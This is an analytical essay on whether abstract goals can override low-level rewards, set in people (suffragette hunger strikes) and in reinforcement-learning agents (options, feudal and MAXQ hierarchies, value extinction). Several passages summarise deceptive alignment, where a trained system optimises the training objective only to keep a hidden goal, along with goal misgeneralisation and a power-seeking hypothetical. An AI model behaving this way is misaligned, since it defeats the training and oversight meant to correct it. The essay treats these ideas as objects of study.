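# Whether abstract goals can override low-level objectives, in people and in learned AI systems

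## What it would mean for an abstract goal to override a reward

People sometimes refuse food for a cause, although hunger is among the strongest signals the body sends. In July 1909 Marion Wallace Dunlop, a campaigner for women's right to vote, was in Holloway Prison in London for stencilling a message on a wall in the House of Commons. She began a fast there because she wanted the authorities to class her as a political prisoner. According to London Museum's *Why did Suffragettes go on hunger strike?*, the prison doctor asked her what she was going to eat, and she replied "My determination". The prison released her after she had fasted for 91 hours.

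An abstract goal is a goal stated in a learned concept that covers many different concrete situations, such as honesty, independence or political equality. A low-level objective is whatever concrete, immediate signals drive an agent towards, such as food when it is hungry. In Wallace Dunlop's cell the two favoured different actions, and her abstract goal overrode her hunger in the ordinary sense that it decided what she did. Developers train many AI systems by rewarding them, and AI safety researchers ask whether such a system could similarly come to hold an abstract goal that overrides the reward. That would be welcome if the goal were honesty and the reward favoured flattery, but much less so if nobody had chosen the goal.

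"Override" can mean at least four things, and in some of them the abstract goal does not prevail over the reward. Distinguishing these meanings requires a few terms.

### Reward, value and goals

Most of the terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a number, the reward, and training pushes it to accumulate as much reward as it can. The nearest thing in a person is primary reward, which the body fixes and nobody has to learn: pain, say, or eating when hungry. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come. Usually it is a discounted sum, in which each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. For rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the discounted return is

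r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

A value function is a learned estimate of the return that will follow from a situation or plan. An agent that chooses by value will often turn down an immediate reward because it expects a greater return later.

Other terms concern the trained system as a whole. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call the criterion by which training selects a system the base objective. In reinforcement learning, this is generally the expected return. The trained system may or may not have a goal of its own. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word "optimizer" for a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is designed to keep water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for ways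 to do so. When a trained system is an optimizer, its internal objective is the learned goal, which they call the "mesa-objective". Programmers don't write this goal down; it is whatever objective the training process found that performed well in the training environment. Inner alignment is the problem of making the learned goal agree with the base objective. Outer alignment is the problem of making the base objective agree with what the programmers intended.

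Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), an essay on the risks of artificial general intelligence, draws much the same line between an agent's "design objectives" and the agent's own goals. Ngo is more skeptical of the idea of an explicitly represented objective, and asks what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. The worry is fair, and it means that nobody can yet point directly to "the learned goal" in people, or perhaps in large neural networks.

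A person's base objective could be either genetic fitness or primary reward. Hubinger and colleagues compare evolution to a training process that selected organisms for genetic fitness but produced brains that pursue other things, so people may, for instance, decide not to have children. They offer this as an analogy and expect it to fail under close scrutiny. In this analogy, hunger is part of what training produced. But a brain also learns within a lifetime, from food and pain among other things, and on that timescale hunger and pain are part of the reward. A hunger striker acts against this primary reward, whether or not she also acts against her genetic fitness. Below, a person's "reward" means primary reward unless otherwise stated.

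With these terms, the four things that go by the name of override are:

(a) The agent forgoes reward now for more reward later.

(b) A learned value outweighs what the reward supports.

(c) The goal alters or resists the reward signal that trains the agent.

(d) There is no conflict, because the concrete goal never applied to the case.

### Less reward now for more later

Suppose that fasting costs 2 at each of three steps and then earns 10, while eating earns 0 throughout. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.9, the fast is worth

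−2 − 1.8 − 1.62 + 7.29 = +1.87

and the agent fasts. With a discount factor of 0.7 the same fast is worth

−2 − 1.4 − 0.98 + 3.43 = −0.95

and the agent eats. The change comes at a factor of about 0.78. Nothing has overridden the reward in either case. Both agents maximise the discounted sum of the same rewards, and they differ only in patience.

An observer who recorded only the immediate rewards could easily miss this, because at each of the three steps the patient agent takes a reward of −2 when it could have had 0. The low-level objective would seem to have been overridden three times. Meanwhile, the value of continuing rises from 1.87 to 4.3 to 7 as the payoff gets closer. The impatient agent would not start the fast, but if it were forced through the first step, the rest would be worth −2 − 1.4 + 4.9 = +1.5, and it would continue voluntarily. An observer who arrived at the second step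 would then see both agents refusing food, even though only the patient one would have started without being forced.

The discount factor can represent the agent's chance of surviving each step rather than its patience. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) describes discounting as a fixed probability, 1 − γ at every step, that the agent permanently enters a "death" state with no further reward. The agent with a factor of 0.9 then has a 73 per cent chance of surviving to collect the 10, and the agent with 0.7 has a 34 per cent chance. This interpretation fits a hunger strike literally, because the striker may die, but it is too simple. It keeps the chance of death the same whatever the agent does, while a real fast raises it. A better model would let the risk depend on the action, which would count against fasting, but the agent's objective would still be a sum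 of rewards.

The claim that a hunger striker was only being patient, giving up food now for a larger reward later, has content only when somebody can say what the rewards were without first looking at what she did. Otherwise a theorist can add later rewards of whatever size the case needs and explain any behaviour as patience. The Women's Social and Political Union, the suffragettes' organisation, gave its hunger strikers military-style medals, often at a breakfast reception after their release, as London Museum records. So perhaps the larger reward was the medal, or the esteem that went with it. Wallace Dunlop was the first to strike, before anybody had made a custom of honouring it, but the theorist can still say that her reward was pride or relief from guilt. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo makes the related complaint that the formalism of utility functions is so broad that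 practically any behaviour maximises some utility function.

### A learned value that the reward doesn't support

Suppose the reward at the end of the fast drops from 10 to 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, fasting is now worth −5.42 + 2.92, or −2.50, and an agent that knew this would eat. An agent whose value function still holds the old figure will fast. In this case the agent's behaviour does depart from what would maximise its reward, which could have either of two causes.

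An agent may fast only because its estimate of the reward from fasting is out of date. If it is still learning, a few more unrewarded fasts will lower that estimate. "Override" seems too strong a word for behavior that lasts only until the error is corrected.

Or the agent could be choosing by a learned goal, independently of the reward. Hubinger and colleagues point out that once training has finished, a system's direct output no longer depends on the base objective. Training selected the system for its score, so its output will tend to score well in familiar conditions, but the system computes its actions from the learned goal. Such an agent might estimate the reward from fasting accurately and fast even if that reward is low. People seem to have this sense of override in mind when they admire hunger strikers and when they worry about AI systems.

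Hubinger and colleagues' point applies only once training has stopped, and a person's training continues. Someone on the fourth day of a fast still receives the signals that shaped her, and her brain, which learns from pain and food, can still learn from them. In a person, or in an AI system that continues to learn while in use, a learned goal must persist while the reward keeps arriving, which is much harder than persisting after the reward has stopped.

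### Acting on the reward signal itself

A goal might also hold out against a reward by changing which rewards follow. A mild and familiar example is a hunger striker who tells her friends to despise her if she eats. Eating would now bring their contempt, so ordinary patience may be enough to keep her from it. Her hunger is unchanged, but she has used one goal to change the other rewards that affect whether she eats.

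In trained systems, a learned goal could override a reward through deceptive alignment, a possibility that Hubinger and colleagues describe. A deceptively aligned system learns enough about the base objective to optimise for it, but only as a means to a different goal. Because the system scores well, training changes it little, and the learned goal survives. The reward stays as the programmers wrote it, but the system resists the effect that the reward would otherwise have on its goal.

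Forgone reward is a poor test for override in general. The deceptive agent may give up no reward during training, so that nobody watching would see a conflict, and still keep a goal that the reward was supposed to replace. The patient agent gives up reward at three steps without overriding anything.

### A goal that never applied

The remaining sense came up in the comments under Ngo's essay. Ngo wrote that if his goal was to put a cup on a table, and he found that he first had to bring about world peace, he wouldn't take up world peace as a means. He would shrug and conclude that he had hit "a crazy edge case". He attributed this to how thinking works rather than to having safe values. In his view, concepts come with a context, and people notice when that context has shifted.

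A commenter asked whether Ngo meant that some human goals have a built-in override. People want cake, for example, but will give it up to look for water when they are dying of dehydration. The commenter suspected a duller explanation, that cake and water are both stand-ins for something more complex that people care about.

Ngo said no. He answered that the goal itself is defined only in a small-scale setting, because the agent doesn't think in ways that extend it to large scales. His example was getting a coffee. Ordering ten coffees instead of one might raise the chance of getting a coffee by 1 per cent, and there are at least two reasons why a person wouldn't do it. She might want to save money, in which case one goal has overridden another. Or she might never have thought of her aim as "have coffee with maximum probability". In that second case no goal has been overridden, and it would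 be a mistake to say that some higher value restrained her, because there was nothing to restrain.

Another commenter objected to Ngo that a difference in scale may not be a difference in goals. Suppose two systems both aim to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. One thinks about the proof, while the other first seizes power and turns the galaxy into a computer. The commenter thought that they may well share a goal, and that the second is just more of an agent because it considers larger and more varied plans. If so, a system's limited scale comes from how it plans, and the limit could disappear as the system became more capable, even if its goal stayed the same. Ngo had already partly conceded this, saying that scale is a property of how the agent thinks about the goal as well as of the goal itself. He was also unsure which kind of goal training would produce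 by default. The absence of a conflict today is therefore only weak evidence that a system that plans further ahead would have none.

None of this helps much with the hunger striker. Hunger is about as well defined in a prison cell as it is anywhere, and it applies directly when food is within reach. Her continuing hunger shows that the conflict is real. A commenter on the forum post *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* made the same point about thirst. The commenter wrote that people can ask themselves whether they want thirst as a goal, but they can't decide not to have it. Other goals have overridden thirst in a handful of people, "but that didn't make them stop being thirsty". The commenter also guessed that nearly all hunger strikers go on taking liquids because thirst is so hard to bear, though according to London Museum, the suffragettes refused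 drink as well as food.

Overriding a drive is different from removing it. While the drive remains, the agent has to resist it at every step and may give in later. Removing the drive ends the conflict, so there is nothing left to override.

Plato's *Republic* (translated by Paul Shorey in *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1930) argues from this persistence that the soul has at least two parts, one that reasons and one that desires. Some people are thirsty and refuse to drink. According to the argument, something in the soul bids them drink, and something else forbids it and "masters that which bids". These must be different parts, because the same part cannot act in opposite ways about the same object at the same time. The observation is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The patient agent in the calculation above also has a persistent cost pulling one way and a benefit pulling the other,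 and a single value function adds them up. Showing that a person or a machine contains two separate systems would take evidence about how it reaches its decisions, not just evidence that it sometimes declines a drink.

### Force and reference

An abstract goal can be about the right thing and still be too weak to override a desire. Plato gives the example of Leontius, who was walking up from the port of Athens when he saw corpses lying at the place of execution. He wanted to look, but the idea also disgusted him. He covered his head and held out for a while, but the desire overcame his scruple, and he ran up to the bodies with his eyes wide open, cursing his eyes for wanting to look.

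The other question is whether a goal still concerns its intended referent, the thing in the world that people meant it to be about. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, say that a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Under this definition, the favoured outcomes may not be the ones people intended. Ngo et al. call it goal misgeneralisation when a policy competently advances an unintended goal in a new situation.

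Hubinger and colleagues give a toy example. An agent learns to find its way through mazes and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in every maze. Then someone puts the agent in a maze with blue doors and with red objects that aren't doors. The agent may go to a door, or it may just as well use the skill it learned in training to go to the red objects. In the second case, a stronger attachment to its goal would only make it reach the red objects more reliably.

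In people too, the force of a goal doesn't show what the goal refers to. A suffragette who began fasting for the vote and ended up fasting for the medal might have endured just as much. If an agent in an experiment gives up reward for a goal, that is evidence of the goal's force, provided that patience can't explain the result. To learn what the goal refers to, the experimenter has to change the surroundings, as with the blue doors, so that the intended object and its stand-ins are in different places.

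## Theory: what a hierarchy of actions does to reward

It is unclear whether people who refuse a drink while thirsty have two separate decision systems, but engineers have built some artificial agents that do. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a high level chooses an extended action or a subgoal, such as leaving the room, and a low level chooses the individual movements. The two levels can have different rewards, so we can work out exactly what happens when those rewards favour different movements.

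The high level usually prevails over the low level, and in a limited sense this is an abstract goal overriding a low-level objective. But the reward from the environment normally trains the high level too, so an agent whose low level always follows the high level can still pursue only the reward that trained the agent as a whole.

### Options

The most widely used description of an extended action comes from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the usual model of an agent's surroundings, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.) They call an extended action an option, and it has three parts:

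- a start set, which contains the states where the agent may begin the option;
- a policy, which selects actions while the option is running;
- a stopping rule, which gives, for each state, the probability that the option ends there.

One of their examples of an option is opening a door. The start set contains the states in which there is a door, the policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the stopping rule ends the option when the door is open. A single movement is also an option, which always lasts one step, so the agent can choose between single movements and longer courses of action in the same way.

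To choose well, the agent needs to know how much reward an option will collect on the way and how good a position it will leave the agent in. Suppose that the agent starts option o in state s, and that the option runs for k steps and stops in state s′. The value of starting it is then

Q(s, o) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′)]

Here E averages over the possible outcomes, including different values of k, and the maximum is over the options o′ available to the agent in s′. This is a Bellman equation, which defines the value of one choice through the value of the choices that come after it. The next choice here comes when the option ends, rather than after one step as in the ordinary Bellman equation.

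The fast from the previous section, with its three steps of negative reward and a payoff of 10, is a simple example of an option. The option is worth 1.87 to the patient agent, the same value it got by adding up the steps one at a time, because grouping the steps into a single "fast" adds no reward.

Sutton and colleagues point out that, in general, options (multi-step behaviors) don't change the highest return an agent can reach, but they make a good plan quicker to find. In a grid of four rooms connected by hallways, the researchers gave an agent ready-made options for walking to each hallway. When the goal was in a hallway, two rounds of calculation produced a complete and optimal plan. After two rounds with single movements, most of the grid still had no useful value estimates.

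Options can also reduce the reward an agent gets. When Sutton and colleagues put the goal in the middle of a room, an agent that had only the hallway options could not walk to it deliberately. The best it could do was run back and forth between hallways until errors in its movement happened to take it to the goal. In the long run it did worse than agents that could also choose single movements. It was getting as much reward as its options allowed, though to an observer its behavior might look like a preference for hallways over the goal.

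### Managers and workers

With options of this kind, the environment's reward counts at both levels. *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1992) proposed a stricter arrangement. Each manager sets tasks for the sub-manager below it and rewards or punishes that sub-manager, and only the lowest level, the worker, acts in the world. Under a rule the paper calls reward hiding, a manager rewards a sub-manager for carrying out its task, even if the task was a mistake, and gives it nothing for failing, even if its actions happen to achieve the manager's own goal.

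A companion rule, information hiding, gives each level little information about the rest of the system. A sub-manager isn't told its manager's task, and a manager observes the world only at the coarse scale of its own commands. Dayan and Hinton expected the whole system to eventually satisfy the highest manager's goal, even though sub-managers don't need to be told what their tasks are for.

Dayan and Hinton tested their feudal system on a maze, which they repeatedly divided into quarters, with a manager for each region. A manager could order a move north, south, east or west, or a search within the current region. In a 32-by-32 maze, the feudal system was slower than ordinary reinforcement learning at first, because many of its movements didn't carry out any command. Later it learned much faster. Dayan and Hinton caution that they had made little effort to tune either system. The feudal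 system also learned to carry out large moves that the current goal didn't require, which helped when they moved the goal. But a worker that knew the larger task could sometimes have done better by bypassing its manager, and they accept this as a drawback of hiding that task from workers.

Later systems often pay the low level by how close it gets to a target. One is HIRO (2018), by Nachum, Gu and colleagues, which appears among the examples in Stanford's *Hierarchy in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 lecture. Its high level outputs a change g that it wants in the current state s. If the low level's next movement leads to state s′, the low level's reward is

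−‖s + g − s′‖

which is the distance still remaining to the target, with a minus sign. The high level earns the environment's reward. The high level also has to learn from old experience, in which it issued commands to a less skilful low level than the one it has now. HIRO deals with this by going back through the record and replacing each old command with one that better fits what the low level actually did.

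*Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, groups all such rewards together as rewards that belong to an option and come from inside the agent. An older name for them is pseudo-rewards. In the survey's example, a robot learning to grasp gets a pseudo-reward when it is holding the object, and the high level separately learns when grasping is useful for the task.

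### Two doors

Suppose a robot is in a room with two doors and has to reach a goal outside. It gets a reward of -1 for every step.

| | Steps to the door | Steps from the door to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door A | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Door B | 5 | 4 | 9 |

If the worker's task is only to leave the room, it goes through door A, which is 3 steps away, instead of door B, which is 5, and the robot takes 13 steps in total. If the worker's task is to leave through door B, the robot takes 9 steps in total.

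*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) uses a similar maze to distinguish two kinds of optimality. A set of policies is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask, given the policies for the subtasks below it. It is hierarchically optimal if no other set of policies that the hierarchy allows would collect more total reward. When the subtask is to leave the room, going through door A is recursively optimal because no other way of leaving does better on that subtask. It isn't hierarchically optimal, because the hierarchy also allows the robot to leave through door B and save 4 steps overall.

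Dietterich's method, MAXQ, guarantees only recursive optimality. He chose this guarantee deliberately, because a subtask is easier to reuse when it depends less on its context. For example, an agent can learn to leave a room without reference to why it is leaving, then reuse that skill for any goal.

A programmer can still fix the two-door case by attaching pseudo-rewards to the doors. If reaching door A earns −10 and reaching door B earns −4, the worker's totals become −13 and −9, and it chooses B without being told to. Dietterich points out that this always works if the programmer guesses the right values. But those values are the rewards for the rest of the journey, which the agent was supposed to learn. Dean and Lin had proposed an algorithm that starts from guesses and corrects them, but it solves the whole hierarchy repeatedly and may be no faster than solving the original problem directly.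 In practice, Dietterich set the pseudo-reward to 0 for successful endings and to a large penalty, such as −100, for all others. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) gives another remedy, which is to include the relevant facts, here the destination, among the subtask's inputs. The worker can then choose its exit by the length of the whole trip.

Mistakes in these definitions can waste far more than 4 steps. Dietterich describes a robot that could move freely between the two rooms of his maze. The subtask for the room containing the goal ended when the robot reached the goal or left the room, which seems a natural way to define it. From most positions a door was closer than the goal, so the robot walked out. Its subtask in the other room was to leave, so it came back in. It would have repeated this forever, completing every subtask without reaching the goal.

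### Obedience and the environment's reward

When a manager orders the worker through door B, the worker takes two more steps than necessary to leave the room. If the worker's local interest is the shortest way out, the manager has overridden that interest. A strictly feudal system builds in this override by rewarding the worker only for obeying. Once the manager has asked for B, the worker gets no reward for going through A.

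The manager has to learn which door to choose, though, and it learns this from the environment's reward. It chooses door B because a total reward of −9 is better than −13. The robot takes two extra steps to leave the room and saves six afterwards, so the system is only accepting a short-term loss for a larger later gain, with the calculation divided between two levels. This overrides the low-level objective but not the base objective.

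The worker would also carry out a mistaken instruction from the manager. Suppose something blocks the corridor behind door B, so that the goal is now 15 steps from that door. Until the manager has learned this, it keeps selecting B, and the robot takes 20 steps when it could have taken 13. Under reward hiding, the worker won't correct the mistake, because it is rewarded for reaching the door. But the longer route reduces the manager's own reward, so if the manager is still learning, it will eventually switch to A.

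A hierarchy can let an abstract goal control what the low level does, but it doesn't make the goal independent of the reward. Suppose a developer trains a manager on users' approval, and users approve of flattery. The manager would learn to command flattery, however abstract its commands were. To command honesty instead, it would have to keep honesty as its own goal while its reward favoured something else, and nothing in the feudal design explains how it could. If it did, the workers would carry out that goal as reliably as any other, including one that nobody had chosen.

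MAXQ fits a hunger striker better than the feudal model does. A feudal manager sets its worker's entire reward, but a striker can't decide to stop being hungry. In MAXQ, each subtask's reward is the environment's reward plus a pseudo-reward. The fast that ends in a payoff of only 4 is worth −2.50. If completing it also earned a pseudo-reward of 3.5, discounted to 2.55, fasting would become the best policy by the subtask's own standard, although the penalty for each missed meal would be unchanged. A programmer sets the pseudo-reward in MAXQ. The laboratory experiments described later bear on whether people's brains produce anything like it.

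### Who can interrupt

In the simplest scheme, call-and-return, only an option's own stopping rule can end the option once it has begun. The high level chooses the option and cannot intervene until it finishes.

Sutton and colleagues studied an agent that instead reconsiders at every step. It compares the value of continuing the current option with the value of choosing again, and switches if choosing again is worth more. They proved that this never lowers the expected return, and raises it whenever there is some chance that a worthwhile switch will come up. In one demonstration, an agent crossed an open space using options that each led to a landmark. It needed 600 steps when it had to go all the way to each landmark, and 474 when it could interrupt an option and cut the corners. The best possible route, using free movement in any direction, took 425.

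Interruption matters for the fast if the news changes on the way. Suppose the agent begins when the payoff is 10 and then learns that it has dropped to 4. If it learns this after one step, the rest of the fast is worth

−2 − 1.8 + 3.24 = −0.56

and it should eat, which is worth 0. If it learns after two steps, only one more missed meal stands between it and the payoff, the rest is worth −2 + 3.6 = 1.6, and it should continue. An agent that can interrupt would do exactly this. A call-and-return agent would finish the fast in both cases, and in the first of them it would be acting against its reward simply because nothing could stop it.

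Whichever level can interrupt an option therefore has final control over it. If the high level can, the option lasts only as long as the high level's estimate of reward supports it. But a designer could just as easily write a stopping rule that ends the fast as soon as hunger passes some threshold, however much the high level values fasting. The high level could then only start the option again. Behaviour alone may not reveal which arrangement is in place, since a hunger striker who decides once and one who decides again at every meal may both last 91 hours.

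The theorem holds only if the values are correct. If an agent's estimates are noisy, reconsidering at every step gives it many chances to abandon a good plan for a bad reason. A binding commitment prevents those mistakes, but it also stops the agent from changing the plan when it has good reason to.

### Why learned options collapse

So far a designer has supplied the options. An agent that learns its own from the environment's reward may well end up with nothing that should be called an option.

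Every option may shrink to a single step. In any state, the option already under way can be worth at most as much as the best option available. A learning process that adjusts the stopping rule according to reward will therefore favor stopping earlier, since that sometimes helps and being unable to stop never does. Small errors in the value estimates also favor stopping, because they often make another option look slightly better. An agent that stops and chooses again at every step has returned to choosing single movements.

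The other possibility is that one option takes over. Single movements are enough to represent an optimal policy, so one option with a flexible enough policy can learn the entire task. If an option gets slightly ahead early on, the agent chooses it more often, and the extra practice puts it further ahead. Eventually the high level makes the same choice every time, so its commands no longer carry any information.

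Both arguments concern what the reward permits. How often either collapse occurs will depend on the algorithm. Stanford's lecturers seem to regard the general problem as familiar. On one slide, they ask why engineers don't train both levels together on the final task and let the system invent its own internal goals. Their answer is that this would produce "a flat policy", meaning one with no hierarchy.

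Designers prevent collapse by adding objectives or constraints that the environment's reward doesn't supply. Klissarov and colleagues describe many methods that give each option its own objective, such as reaching a doorway, and others that restrict the stopping rule. An option might have a constant 1 in 10 chance of ending at each step, so that it lasts ten steps on average. A designer can also subtract a little reward for each switch, so that the agent switches only when the gain is larger than the penalty. This penalty partly reflects a real constraint, because choosing again takes computation. If the high level is a large language model that reasons at length before it picks a skill, running each skill for many steps means it reasons less often. Klissarov and colleagues note that the agent then responds less well when conditions change.

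An agent of this kind therefore won't learn, from the environment's reward alone, to keep a goal for longer than the expected reward justifies. Some people appear to do this. If they do, either the effort of reconsidering is part of the reason or they value their goals for their own sake.

### Two-level robot controllers

Such hierarchies are now common in robotics. Stanford's lecture lists Physical Intelligence's π0.5, Nvidia's GR00T N1, Figure's Helix and Google's Gemini Robotics as current examples. The high level receives an instruction such as "Bake a cheesecake" and produces intermediate goals, often as short phrases. The low level turns each goal into motor commands and runs at a higher frequency.

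The lecture's training recipe divides reward the same way feudal learning does. Engineers train the low level only to accomplish whatever goal it receives, and they train the high level on the original task. Ideally, each level would train with the finished version of the other, but neither is finished yet. The advice is to train the levels separately at first and then adapt at least one to the other's deficiencies.

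Engineers also have to decide when the high level should choose a new subgoal. If it waits until the low level has finished, the robot needs a reliable way to tell that a subgoal is complete, and a robot that misjudges this can get stuck permanently. If the high level chooses after a fixed number of steps, a wrong subgoal does damage only until the next choice, but frequent choices take more computation. A fixed interval also lets the high level replace a subgoal that the low level has not finished.

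However, engineers train many of these robots without environmental reward at either level. They record people performing a task, label each segment of the recording with a phrase, and train both levels to imitate the recordings. According to the Stanford lecture, improving large hierarchical robot controllers with reinforcement learning is still an open research direction. So the conclusion about feudal managers doesn't directly apply to these robots. The high level is trained to match the demonstrators, so its choices will serve the reward only as far as theirs did.

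Some designs use reward at only one level. In *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026) built agents that collect fruit in a simulated world, sometimes with a partner that may be seeking different fruit. Reinforcement learning trained only the level that chooses which fruit to pursue. The low level learned to move by imitating other agents, so it has no reward for the higher level to override. The paper's rationale is that the best way to reach an apple is the same for every agent, while whether to pursue one depends on the goals of the agent and its partner.

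A person can also take over the high level directly. In *Yell At Your Robot*, a 2024 system by Shi, Hu and colleagues that the lecture describes, an onlooker tells the robot what to do differently, for example to avoid pouring outside the bag. The spoken correction replaces the high level's command, and the low level carries it out as usual. The engineers then retrain only the high level on the corrections. In the demonstration that followed, the robot could correct itself. This is probably the plainest override in the field, and it works because the low level has learned to follow a phrase regardless of its source.

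It isn't clear that two separate networks are needed. A single network can output a subgoal before choosing a movement, much as language models write out a chain of thought, and it can learn from the same labelled recordings. According to the lecture, there is "no conclusive empirical comparison (yet)". Klissarov and colleagues go further and argue that a system is hierarchical because of how it learns, so a single network may contain options without any visible boundary between levels. Later experiments on sequence models are relevant to that claim.

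### Feedback and reward for each level

Klissarov and colleagues suggest that hierarchy could help people supervise AI systems. Few people could judge a list of forces at a robot's joints, but many could judge "reach the stairs" followed by "descend to the first floor". If supervising the high level were enough, developers could set an abstract goal there and leave the lower levels to choose the detailed actions.

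What an agent with two levels can learn from people depends partly on the kind of feedback they give. In *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Yan and Lipton assumed that people can judge only outputs below a certain size. If people give numerical scores, the agent can combine scores for small pieces of behaviour into a good policy for the whole task, and its average shortfall per attempt shrinks towards zero as it makes more attempts. Yan and Lipton show that if people only rank one output above another, the agent needs feedback at both levels.

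The example of the two doors shows why ranking the pieces of a route might not be enough. Door A ranks first on the walk to the door, at 3 steps against 5, and door B ranks first on the walk from the door to the goal, at 4 steps against 10. The whole route is 13 steps through A and 9 through B, so B is better. If the goal moves so that it is only 5 steps from A and still 4 from B, both rankings stay the same, but the route through A now takes 8 steps and is better than the route through B. Adding up scores for the pieces would reveal the change, but with only rankings, somebody has to compare the whole routes.

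Writing rewards raises a similar difficulty. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) compared a "flat" reward, which depends only on the current state and movement, with a pair of rewards, one for each level. The high-level reward can depend on the previous subtask as well as the next one, and the low-level reward can depend on the current subtask. In one simulated kitchen, the agent had to carry apples and eggs to a sink. The high-level instruction was to alternate between the two, and the low-level instruction was to keep away from a stool when fetching or carrying an egg. In a rescue simulation, the agent had to deliver all supplies of one type before starting on another, and to avoid hazardous zones while carrying them. In a third simulation, it had to make a salad, chopping the vegetables in a particular order.

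GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the reward code from these instructions, with 24 attempts for each arrangement. Qian and colleagues then trained agents on the usable rewards, on top of the ordinary reward for finishing the task. Among the agents that finished, these percentages followed the high-level instruction perfectly:

| Simulation | Flat reward | A reward for each level |
|---|---|---|
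| Rescue | 12.5 | 76.9 |
| Apples and eggs | 0 | 87.5 |
| Salad | 10 | 92.9 |

The percentages come from small numbers of agents, and the 12.5 per cent for the rescue task looks like luck. Of five agents trained with no reward for the instructions, one followed the high-level instruction perfectly. Thirty people who watched videos from the rescue and salad simulations also rated the agents with a reward for each level much higher. For delivering one type of supply at a time, those agents averaged 4.76 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 2.42 for agents with the flat reward.

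A flat reward can't express "alternate between apples and eggs" here, because the current state doesn't record what the agent delivered last. It could if a designer added the last delivery to the state. The salad simulation suggests that adding information to the state wouldn't always help. A flat reward could have expressed the chopping order there, but only one of the flat rewards that GPT-4o wrote did so. The flat reward code had to use coordinates to detect whether the agent was chopping an onion, while a reward at the level of subtasks could refer to chopping an onion directly.

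Avoiding the stool was a low-level problem. The flat rewards penalised agents for being near it only when they picked something up or put it down, so the agents didn't avoid it on the way. They averaged −35.2 on that instruction, worse than the −23.4 of agents with no reward for it. The high-level reward covers only the order of the subtasks, so an agent can alternate apples and eggs flawlessly and still walk past the stool with every egg. Qian and colleagues mainly compare flat rewards with rewards for both levels, which doesn't measure how much an agent loses when only one level has a designed reward. The salad simulation comes closest to testing this, because they designed a reward only for its high level. That worked well, but the low-level policies were already fixed.

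## Theory: how a learned concept can gain force against the reward that trained it

A manager that learns from users' approval could keep commanding honesty only if it continued to value honesty when flattery earned more approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning works against this, because the learned value of a goal fades once pursuing that goal stops bringing reward. We can calculate how fast the value fades and how much various factors would slow the decline.

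### Extinction

The standard way to learn values from experience is temporal-difference learning. After each experience the agent adjusts its value V:

V ← V + α(r + γV′ − V)

Here r is the reward just received, V′ is the value of the next situation, and γ is the discount factor. The part in brackets is the prediction error, or how much better things turned out than V predicted. The learning rate α is the share of that error that the agent corrects in a single update.

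Suppose an agent gives the concept of independence a value of 10, but acting for independence then brings no reward and leads to nothing else the agent values, so r and V′ are both 0. If α is 0.1, the value loses a tenth with each experience. It falls to 9, then 8.1, and is about 1.2 after 20 experiences. Psychologists call this decline "extinction". If each experience instead brings a reward of −1, as a missed meal might, the value drops below zero at the 23rd.

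This is only a toy illustration. A brain probably doesn't store a single number for independence, and nobody knows what α would be for a political ideal. But people hold such ideals for decades, so if their brains learn in anything like this way, something has to sustain the value. Here is the same value of 10 after 20 occasions, with different things sustaining it:

| What sustains the value | Value after 20 occasions |
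|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2 |
| Other people's approval, worth 6 each time | 6.5 |
| The concept generates reward equal to 90 per cent of its own current value | 8.2 |
| The agent avoids 18 of the 20 occasions | 8.1 |
| The learning rate drops from 0.1 to 0.01 | 8.2 |
| Learning stops | 10 |

With steady approval, the value moves towards whatever the approval is worth and stays there until the approval stops. Self-generated reward is stranger. The concept itself supplies most of the reward that the agent was expecting, so the prediction error is small:

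V ← V + 0.1(0.9V − V) = 0.99V

The value now takes 69 experiences to halve, instead of 7. If the concept returned 100 per cent of its value, that value would never fade. Above 100 per cent, the value would grow without limit, so a brain that worked like this would need some way to keep the percentage down.

Self-generated reward also magnifies reward from outside. If self-generated reward is 90 per cent of the current value, an outside reward of 1 per experience holds the value at 10 indefinitely. A hunger striker whose friends' approval only slightly outweighed her hunger could therefore stay as committed as ever. An outside penalty of 1 per experience would eventually lower the value from 10 to −10, but the value would take about 69 experiences to reach zero.

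Three of the cases in the table end at about 8, so an observer couldn't tell why a goal had lasted just from how well it had lasted. Adding a reward would help distinguish the self-rewarding agent from the slow learner, because an extra reward of 1 adds 0.1 to the self-rewarding agent's value at each experience but only 0.01 to the slow learner's. Expectation can also look like self-generated reward. If acting for independence always leads to more acting for independence, V′ equals V, and with γ at 0.9 the value again loses only 1 per cent each time.

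### Slack, culture and self-generated reward

In 2023 Beren Millidge, who has studied both neuroscience and machine learning, proposed an account of human values in which self-generated reward plays a large part. He warned that the account went well beyond what science had established and was almost certainly wrong in many details.

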